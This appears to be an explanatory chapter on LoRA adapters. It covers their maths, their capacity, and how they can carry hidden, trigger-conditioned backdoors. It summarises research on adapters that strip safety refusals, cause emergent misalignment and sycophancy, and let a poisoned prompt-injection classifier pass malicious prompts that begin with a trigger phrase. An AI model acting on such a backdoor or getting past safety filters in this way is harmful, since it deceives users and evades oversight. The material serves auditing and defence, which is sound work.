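# LoRA adapters as a way to inject behaviour into a model, and how to audit them

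## What is a low-rank adapter?

A low-rank adapter is a small set of trained numbers that changes the behaviour of an existing language model when loaded on top of it. The name comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) as a way to fit one large model to many tasks with limited computing resources. People use adapters to give a general model a skill, such as turning plain questions into database queries, or a style of answering. An adapter can also remove a model's refusals, or add a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase.

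People share many adapter files on public sites. An adapter's weights are tables of decimals, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the adapter behaves as described. Anyone who wants to check an adapter first needs to know what those tables are.

### Weight matrices and fine-tuning

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector has 4,096 entries in many mid-sized models and 12,288 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix gives a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones.

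Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, four matrices (the query, key, value and output projections) determine which earlier tokens affect the current one and what information is taken from them. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), uses two matrices, or three in many newer models, to transform each token's vector separately. Two models of the same design differ only in the numbers in these matrices, even if they behave very differently.

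Pretraining sets the model's weights by having it predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each step, the training program measures the model's error, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce it (the gradient), and moves the weight slightly. Full fine-tuning does this to all the weights, so the program has to keep their gradients and the optimizer's running averages in memory alongside the weights themselves. Hu and colleagues report that this took 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, compared with 350 gigabytes using their method. Full fine-tuning also produces a second complete model. A hundred fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy and a hundred adapters take up 354 gigabytes.

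Most of this storage is also probably wasted. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that fine-tuning data is small and narrow next to pretraining data, so a terabit of weights ends up storing a megabit or a gigabit of new information. Hu and colleagues started from a related finding that models can be fine-tuned successfully even when the weights move only within a small random subspace. They guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to each matrix is also simple, in a sense that linear algebra makes exact. If so, one can freeze the pretrained model (the base model) and train only a compact description of the change.

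### The formula

Take one weight matrix W, with d_out rows and d_in columns, and an input vector x. Without an adapter the output is y = Wx. With one it is

y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands them into a vector of length d_out, the constant α/r scales the result, and the layer adds it to its ordinary output. The weight change, written ΔW, is the product (α/r)BA, which has the same shape as W. Training keeps W fixed and adjusts only A and B.

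The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the weight change can act. At rank 1, Ax is a single number that measures how far the input points along one direction, and B turns that number into a multiple of one fixed vector. The adapter adds this multiple to the layer's output, so the input affects only the size and sign of what is added. At rank 16, the adapter has sixteen such pairs, each with one input direction and one output vector.

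Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros before training. The product is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. If both factors started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. With A random and B zero, the first training step changes B, and after that A can change too. Hu and colleagues used a Gaussian distribution for A, while Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for its fine-tuning library, gives a uniform distribution as the default.

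The other constant, α, scales the adapter's effect, and the trainer fixes it in advance. Dividing it by r keeps early training about the same at any rank. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves so close across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was making their program ignore the rank. They used α = 32 throughout, while Hugging Face's defaults are α = 8 and r = 8. A variant called rank-stabilized LoRA divides α by the square root of r instead.

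Someone inspecting an adapter cannot tell its strength from A and B alone, because doubling α doubles the weight change even if A and B stay the same. Individual entries of A or B also mean little, because doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves their product, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 trained numbers, or 0.78% as many as the full matrix holds. In general, the adapter has r(d_in + d_out) trained numbers, so its size grows in proportion to the rank.

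The same arithmetic gives the size of a whole adapter. *CrossVLA* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, reports an adapter of rank 32 on 128 matrices of width 4,096. The formula gives 128 × 32 × 8,192, or 33.55 million numbers, which matches the paper's figure and is 0.44% of the model. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices per layer, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adapters can be much larger. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion trained numbers at rank 256 on all layers, close to 9% of the model.

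Hu and colleagues tested adapters of ranks from 1 to 64 on GPT-3 to see how low the rank could go. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, adapters on the query and value matrices reached 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, with results typically varying by half a point between runs. Full fine-tuning reached 73.8%. But WikiSQL is a narrow task, and Hu and colleagues did not expect such a low rank to work for every task. For example, if a task is in a different language from the one used in pretraining, retraining the whole model could well do better.

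### Singular values

Rank gives the number of directions in which a weight change can act. Singular values give its strength along each of them. A two-by-two matrix is enough to see how this works:

| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 2 | 1 |
| row 2 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the vector (1, 1) by this matrix gives (3, 3), which points in the same direction but is three times as long. Multiplying (1, −1) leaves it unchanged. These scaling factors, 3 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. Every other input is a combination of those two vectors, so the two directions and their scaling factors describe the matrix completely. For most matrices, the output points in a different direction from the input, so each singular value comes with one input direction and one output direction. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to find these values and directions.

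Suppose we keep only the stronger direction. The matrix becomes 1.5 in all four places. It still sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), but it sends (1, −1) to zero. This matrix has rank 1, and it is the product of a column (1.5, 1.5) and a row (1, 1), which is to say of a very small B and a very small A. No other matrix of rank 1 lies closer to the original. (There is no saving at this size, since the two factors hold four numbers and so did the matrix. The saving comes with width.)

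A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096-wide matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values out of a possible 4,096, and a few of the 16 may account for most of its effect. Hu and colleagues compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 trained on the same model and found that only the top direction overlapped substantially between the two. They suspected that much of the rest was noise picked up in training.

They also compared a weight change with the matrix it modified, the query matrix in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The base matrix had a norm of 61.95 and the rank-4 weight change a norm of 6.91, about a ninth as large. But in the directions where the change acted, the base matrix had a strength of only 0.32, so the change was about 21.5 times as strong there. The base matrix was weaker still in random directions,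 with a strength of 0.02. Hu and colleagues concluded that an adapter amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but made little use of. These numbers come from one matrix in one model, so they only weakly support a general account of fine-tuning, but they do show that a weight change can be modest in overall size and still dominate the directions in which it acts.

### Where adapters attach

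Each adapted matrix gets its own A and B, and the trainer chooses which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLP for simplicity. With about 18 million trained parameters on GPT-3, they got 73.7% on WikiSQL by adapting the query and value matrices, and 71.4% by adapting query and key. Raschka, in *where to insert lora adapters*, traces the common habit of adapting only query and value to this experiment, and notes that the experiment did not test adapting the MLP.

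Later results count against adapting only the attention matrices. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a set of instructions and could match full fine-tuning only with adapters on every linear matrix in the transformer layers. Once those were in place, the rank made no difference to the result. Thinking Machines found that an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did clearly worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, even though each had about a quarter of a billion trained parameters. Dettmers and colleagues found some gain from adapting attention as well as the MLP, but Thinking Machines found none.

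Hugging Face's library still adapts the query and value matrices by default, with an option to adapt all linear layers. An auditor will encounter both kinds of adapter, and a method that inspects only the attention matrices would miss a change in the MLP.

### Separate or merged

An adapter can stay separate from the base model while the model runs. The layer then computes Wx and the adapter's contribution separately and adds them. This lets many adapters share one copy of the base model, and current serving software can keep several in memory and answer requests for different ones in the same batch. In an example from Hugging Face, the base model handles the English sentences in a batch, one adapter handles the French and another handles the German. Switching an adapter off restores the base model exactly.

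The alternative is merging, which adds ΔW to W and leaves an ordinary model with no sign of a separate adapter. Merging was one of LoRA's selling points in 2021, because other adapters of the time inserted extra layers that slowed the model down. On GPT-2 medium, with a single short input, Hu and colleagues found that two such designs increased latency by 21% and 30%. A merged LoRA adapter adds no delay because the merged matrix has the same shape as W. However, a merged model can no longer apply different adapters to different requests in one batch.

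While the adapter is separate, an auditor can get the weight change directly from its file and run the model with and without it. Someone who receives only a merged model has to find the right base model and subtract its weights to recover the change.

### Common variants

Three variants of LoRA come up often. QLoRA, from Dettmers and colleagues, stores the frozen base model at 4 bits per weight and trains an ordinary 16-bit adapter on top. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, little enough for a single GPU. DoRA, which *ChainDoRA* (2026) describes and builds on, splits a weight matrix into lengths and directions, trains the lengths separately and uses the LoRA factors to update the directions. *AdaLoRA* (2023) writes the weight change in the form of a singular value decomposition and prunes the less important singular values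 during training, so matrices that need more rank get more.

The differences affect inspection. A QLoRA adapter is the same pair of factors as an ordinary LoRA adapter. DoRA adds very little to the file (34.08 million trained numbers against 33.55 million in *CrossVLA*'s comparison), but it also rescales the base matrix, so the total change to the weights may not be low-rank.

### Terms for backdoors and their detection

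A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a kind of input, such as a sentence with an unusual grammatical structure. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), a study of backdoored adapters, defines a backdoor as a function that returns the attacker's output if the trigger is present and the model's normal output otherwise. The attacker needs the normal output too, because few people would use an adapter that did its stated job badly.

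Two numbers describe how a backdoored adapter behaves. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on the stated task with no trigger present, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. For example, an adapter might sort film reviews into positive and negative, with a backdoor that makes it call any review containing a certain odd phrase positive. If it gets 188 of 200 ordinary reviews right, its clean accuracy is 94%. If someone then adds the phrase to 100 negative reviews and the adapter calls 97 of them positive, its attack success rate is 97%. The test has to use negative reviews because the adapter could call a positive review positive without the backdoor. A tester who does not know the phrase sees only the clean accuracy.

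A detector is a program that gives each adapter a suspicion score. Suppose a detector scores three backdoored adapters at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it flags everything above 0.5, it catches two of the three backdoored adapters and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless adapters it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces that rate to zero and still catches two backdoored adapters. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.35 instead catches all three and leaves the rate at 25%.

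These figures depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require one. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random bad adapter above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one bad and one harmless adapter. The bad adapter scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.4 and the harmless adapter scores 0.7, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

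A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms if bad adapters are rare. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it will flag about 100 of every 10,000 harmless adapters, and someone has to investigate each one.

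## How much behaviour can a small adapter hold?

An adapter with less than 1% as many parameters as its base model can remove nearly all of the model's refusals or raise its mathematics scores by many points. To measure how much adapters can hold, researchers have shrunk them until a behaviour disappeared and filled them with random data until no more would fit. Thirteen parameters are enough for some changes because the base model can nearly produce the behaviour already, but when a behaviour depends on information the base model lacks, the adapter has to store all of that information.

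### Intrinsic dimension

The idea that fine-tuning needs few degrees of freedom is slightly older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only d numbers per task, with d as low as 10, and used a fixed random projection to turn them into a change to the whole model:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, z is the list of d trained numbers, and P is a fixed projection. If d is 2, training can only move the weights within a random plane through the pretrained weights. It would be surprising to find a good paraphrase detector on such a plane, or in a random subspace of a few hundred dimensions, when the full space has hundreds of millions.

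Aghajanyan and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest dimension d that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, this was 207 on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases and 774 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 1,608 and 8,030.

Both tests have yes-or-no answers, so 90% of the full score is a lenient target. The trend during pretraining is better evidence. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. It also tended to be lower for larger models. The researchers concluded that pretraining works like a compression scheme for language tasks, so a better model needs less added information to specify a task.

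### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Paraphrase detection is easy for a modern model. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used programming and mathematics as harder tests. For each subject, they trained Llama-2-7B by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. They also trained it by instruction tuning on questions with answers, using 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. The table gives the highest share of test problems solved with a rank-256 adapter and with full fine-tuning.

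| Training | Rank-256 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining on code, the adapter needed all 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. In instruction tuning, it matched full fine-tuning, but on code it did so only at a high rank. After four passes through the code examples, rank 16 reached only 35.8% and rank 64 only 41.7%.

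Biderman and colleagues also found that capturing 90% of the variation in the weight changes from full fine-tuning on raw code took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than adapters usually have. This is evidence against the assumption behind LoRA that fine-tuning changes are naturally low-rank. However, they note that a low-rank change might still work just as well, since nothing in full fine-tuning favours low-rank changes.

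Thinking Machines got a more favourable result for adapters in 2025 by following the training loss at ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved along the same curve. Lower-rank adapters followed it for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They went on learning after that, but more slowly, so an adapter that runs out of capacity becomes inefficient and does not simply stop. Thinking Machines concluded that LoRA matches full fine-tuning if it covers all the layers and has more capacity than the data require, which in its experiments included small and medium-sized instruction sets. (One exception was training with large batches, where adapters did worse at every rank.)

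The two studies agree about continued pretraining but disagree about ordinary instruction data, where Biderman and colleagues found the commonly used ranks inadequate for code. Differences in training settings may explain some of the disagreement. Both groups found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and Biderman and colleagues found that training at high ranks is very sensitive to the scaling constant α.

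Adapters also do less damage to the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning does. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, while the rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters forget less even when both methods fit the task equally well, which suggests that the difference isn't only due to adapters learning less. At high learning rates, however, the adapters forgot more. Normal scores on general tests therefore give an auditor little evidence about what else an adapter has changed. The same paper also describes structural traces that LoRA leaves in merged weights.

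### Capacity in bits

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the storage limit directly. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A random choice among 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, and if the model gets better at predicting one, the adapter must have stored information about that particular sequence. Tan and colleagues added sequences until the total stopped rising. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters they got these results:

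| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits stored per trained number |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |

The MLP's advantage over attention, which Thinking Machines found on ordinary tasks, therefore also holds for meaningless data. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained number, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. Tan and colleagues tested no larger models. If adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model also store 2 bits per trained number, a rank-16 adapter on all its linear layers, with about 40 million trained numbers, could store 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data.

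This figure helps clarify the disagreement over instruction data. Thinking Machines estimates that memorizing a text takes at most about one bit per token. Continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens could therefore require up to 20 billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model holds about 1.3 billion, so it is unsurprising that the adapter fell short. But the code instruction set has only 73 million tokens, and a rank-16 adapter, which by this estimate could just hold all of it, still did much worse than full fine-tuning. Capacity alone probably doesn't explain that result, and slow learning or unsuitable settings are likelier causes.

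### Why reinforcement learning needs less

All the results so far come from supervised training, which adjusts the weights until the model reproduces a given correct answer token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common version, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and compares each score with the group's average.

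If an answer is scored only as right or wrong, it provides at most one bit of information about what the trainer wants, even if it runs to thousands of tokens. Thinking Machines derives this from the form of the update in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The update multiplies the direction in weight space that would make the sampled answer more likely by a single number for how far the answer scored above or below average. The direction depends only on the model and the answer, so all the update's information about the scoring rule comes from that number.

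Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, training could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trained numbers, more than enough to hold that much information, and rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines warns that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more from each answer.

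Supervised training and training on scored samples also differ in how much of their information is useful. A worked solution contains both the reasoning that matters and incidental wording. Supervised training cannot separate them, so the adapter uses capacity on both. With scored samples, the effects of wording unrelated to the score average out.

Tan and colleagues compared supervised training with GRPO by using each to train the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition. The base model got 77% right, and both methods raised this to about 94%. By then the supervised adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO adapter about 57. The GRPO adapter stored some of this information because the model often sampled the right answer during training, and each reward reinforced that whole answer.

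### Thirteen trained numbers

The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter, at rank 1, still has about 3 million trained numbers on an 8-billion-parameter model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. It takes the strongest two singular directions of each of the base model's weight matrices and recombines them using a few fixed random matrices. Training only sets how much of each random matrix to use. Many weight matrices can share these settings, so the adapter can be as small as a single number.

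Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, less than a third of the information in one of Tan and colleagues' random sequences. Supervised training reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

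The size of the gain is uncertain. In a second experiment, with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2%, a baseline taken from an earlier study, to 91.8%. The final scores in the two experiments agree, but the gain was 15 points in the first and less than 4 in the second. A difference in prompting or in how the graders read answers could explain this gap, in which case part of the 15-point gain came from learning the expected format. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full training raised it to 55.2%.

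The base model could already do most of this mathematics before training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was in its weights and that training changed only the style, for instance by making the answers longer, which is known to help on such problems. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, as Aghajanyan and colleagues had found with much older models. All the tests were in mathematics, so nobody knows whether a few dozen bytes could do as much in other fields.

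### Removing refusals

A small adapter can undo a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this for less than $200 to what was then the most capable model with public weights. The adapter cut the refusal rate on 783 harmful requests from 95% to 0.6%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 62% to 63%. The model also refused fewer requests to reproduce copyrighted text, a category absent from the adapter's training data.

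Later work has found that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several such studies and describes methods intended to prevent this. One method, SafeLoRA, compares the adapter's weight change with the one made by safety training, and corrects the adapter where the two conflict.

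Although LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning, it does not reliably preserve refusals. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on models that take images as well as text. When the training data contained some harmful examples, the LoRA models ended up less safe but about equally helpful. With those examples removed, the two methods gave similar results, which suggests that the adapters had learned the few harmful examples more readily. Adapters can also be used to make a model safer. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes adding refusals with an adapter trained only on safety examples.

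### Changes of character

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated matters. They called this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect from a single rank-1 adapter.

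Like a rank-1 adapter, a steering vector acts along a single direction. It is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal state while the model runs, without changing any weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors derived from a narrow task made several models broadly misaligned, some much more severely than others.

The effect is less dependable than the first reports implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using rank-32 adapters for the open ones. Each model was also trained on secure code as a control, because any fine-tuning can lower alignment a little. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Given an opening about what the writer would do after a betrayal,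 DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

GPT-4o showed the misalignment again. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters, scored clearly lower than their controls in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.1 points lower in one run and 4.4 in the other, and Qwen3-235B was 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three more models showed the misalignment in only one run. It appeared late in training, after the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so stopping early usually avoided it.

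Emergent misalignment depends on the training data as well as model size, so smaller models cannot be assumed safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

Researchers now use small adapters to make deliberately misaligned models for testing safety methods. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used rank-32 adapters to give models of 7 to 70 billion parameters several faults. The smaller models learned to exploit flaws in how a task is scored from about 1,000 examples. About 20 examples were enough to teach sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

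### Re-weighting and new knowledge

A common explanation is that small adapters mostly re-weight what the base model can already do. A pretrained model was trained on arguments, insults, worked solutions and villains' speeches, and can continue a text in any of these ways with some probability. The adapter only has to make some continuations more likely, which takes little information.

The explanation fits the 13-number result and the loss of refusals. Lermen and colleagues' adapter did not have to teach the model the content of its harmful answers, because the model had already learned it in pretraining. The explanation also partly fits emergent misalignment. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a model's internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning can partly predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein found that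 models that started out better aligned lost more alignment. This would be expected if training wears away something already present, but they caution that those models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Re-weighting cannot account for facts that the base model never learned. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data, in the form of random two-digit and eight-digit codes for invented users, which no base model could have learned before. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. The adapter stored more of a code that was repeated in the data. Over three passes, it stored 4.5 of an eight-digit code's 26.4 bits when the code occurred once in the data, and 23.8 when it occurred 16 times. GRPO stored none of the secrets, because it can only reinforce answers that the model happens to produce. The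 model never produced any of the eight-digit codes, and it produced the two-digit ones too rarely to learn them.

An adapter can also store information when the model it is attached to has not been pretrained. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a network with random weights and let training adjust the overall scale of the network's outputs. A rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per trained parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on a pretrained model with the same adjustment. Pretraining reduces how much the adapter must store for a task but does not increase the adapter's capacity.

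Adapter size therefore matters most when the adapter has to store new knowledge. *Teaching Specific Scientific Knowledge into Large Language Models through Additional Training* (2023) tried to teach Llama 2 specific scientific facts and got its best results at a rank of about 100, above the usual 4 to 64. Even so, the limit is high compared with what a hidden behaviour might require. At 26.4 bits each, 10 megabytes would hold about three million eight-digit codes. A backdoor's output may be something the base model can already produce. The adapter then mainly has to store the link between that output and an arbitrary trigger, although the rank this takes depends on the kind of trigger.

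## How can an adapter act only on certain inputs?

A backdoored adapter adds the same weight change to the model on every input, but alters the answer only when the trigger is present. The check for the trigger is part of the matrix multiplication, not a separate rule in the file. A weight change of rank 1 is enough to show how it works.

### A gate made of two vectors

At rank 1, the factor A is a single row of numbers, a, and the factor B is a single column, b. Leaving out the scaling constant, the layer's output is

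y = Wx + b(a·x)

The dot product a·x multiplies the matching entries of a and x and adds up the results. For vectors of a given length, it is largest when the two point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. So a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and b determines what it adds.

Suppose a·x is 0.02 on ordinary text and 5 on the trigger. The adapter then adds 0.02b in the first case and 5b in the second, which is 250 times as much. If b pushes the model towards a certain answer, the push is negligible without the trigger and strong with it.

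Gaps of this size are easy to get because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. If a has length 1, and x has length 5 and points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, a·x typically has a magnitude of about 5/√4,096, or 0.08. A real model's vectors are not random, though. Related words tend to have similar vectors, so a gate that responds to one word may also respond to related words.

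Training sets the vector a. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors in the training examples, and the weight on each one depends on whether adding more of b would reduce the error there. Training therefore moves a towards the vectors of examples with the trigger and away from those of examples where b would increase the error. This tends to align the vector with a feature that the triggered examples share and the others lack. If the triggered examples share several such features, the data don't determine which one the adapter will use.

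### From a graded response to a switch

The adapter's addition is proportional to a·x, so halving a·x halves the addition. The model's nonlinear steps can turn this graded effect into something close to an on/off switch.

One such step is the choice of the next token. The model gives every possible token a score, softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and in the simplest setting the model outputs the most probable token. For example, a classifier that must answer "injection" or "benign" might score "injection" 4 points higher on a malicious prompt. Suppose b reduces this lead by 1 point for each unit of a·x.

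| a·x | Lead of "injection" | Probability of "injection" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.98 | 98% | injection |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 82% | injection |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | benign |

At 2.5 the adapter pushes half as hard as at 5, but the answer does not change. An adapter can therefore require two conditions at once. If each of two words contributes 2.5, either word alone leaves the answer unchanged, but both together reverse it. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack of this general kind, the Composite Backdoor Attack, which used QLoRA to train in a trigger made of several keys scattered over different parts of the input.

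The MLP layers contain another nonlinear step. Between its matrices, an MLP applies an activation function, which in its simplest form passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that the base weights give one unit of the MLP the value −1 and the adapter adds a·x to it. On ordinary text the total is −0.98 and the unit outputs zero. On the trigger the total is 4 and the unit outputs 4. Later layers then receive nothing from this unit on ordinary text, so the small leak of 0.02 has disappeared. (Most current models use smoother functions that let a little through.)

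The trigger and the answer are usually at different places in the text. The gate may respond at the trigger's tokens, while the model produces its answer after the last token of the prompt. Attention carries the information from the trigger to the answer, and an adapter can use the attention the base model already has.

### Conditional adapters in ordinary use

Any adapter that has learned a task treats some inputs differently from others, so acting only on certain inputs is not suspicious in itself. Some designs make the condition explicit. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) introduced an adapter from IBM Research that stays off until a short invocation sequence appears in the text.

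Activated LoRA is meant to make it faster to switch on an adapter partway through a conversation. As a model processes text, it stores the attention keys and values for each token so that it does not have to calculate them again. An ordinary adapter changes those keys and values, so switching one on partway through means running the whole conversation through the model again. Activated LoRA applies the adapter's weights only from the invocation sequence onwards and reuses everything that the base model stored before it. Greenewald and colleagues measured speedups of up to 35 times for the adapter's part of the work. Across seven tasks and four models, they found no consistent difference in accuracy from ordinary LoRA, although Activated LoRA adapters sometimes needed a higher rank.

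They trained such adapters for small jobs within a longer exchange. One rates how certain the model should be of its last answer, on a scale from 0 to 9. Another decides whether a set of documents can answer a question, and a third rewrites a question so that it makes sense on its own. A fourth flags attempts to get the model to ignore its restrictions, and was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary LoRA adapter. According to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), Hugging Face's fine-tuning library now includes the method.

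In Activated LoRA, the software switches the adapter on when the invocation sequence appears, so the adapter's publisher has to declare that sequence. A backdoor's condition exists only in the weights, and its publisher has good reason not to disclose it.

### Installing a backdoor with 25 examples

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides the most detailed measurements of how an adapter acquires such a condition. The base model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small chat model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The adapter's stated task was to detect prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model disregard its instructions, by labelling each prompt "injection" or "benign". A developer might use such a classifier to filter the prompts sent to another model, and anyone who knew of a backdoor in the classifier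 could then get past the filter.

The clean training set had 546 labelled prompts. Lelle copied some of the malicious ones, added the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" to the start of each copy, and added the copies to the training set with the label "benign". (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) The adapter had rank 16 and covered all the attention and MLP matrices. The test set had 116 prompts, 60 of them malicious. Attack success was the share of those 60 that the adapter failed to label "injection" when the phrase came first.

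Trained on 25 poisoned examples, the adapter let through all 60 malicious prompts when they began with the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without poisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples, clean accuracy was 94.8%, a difference of one prompt in the test set. A user who checked the adapter on ordinary test data would have had no reason to reject it.

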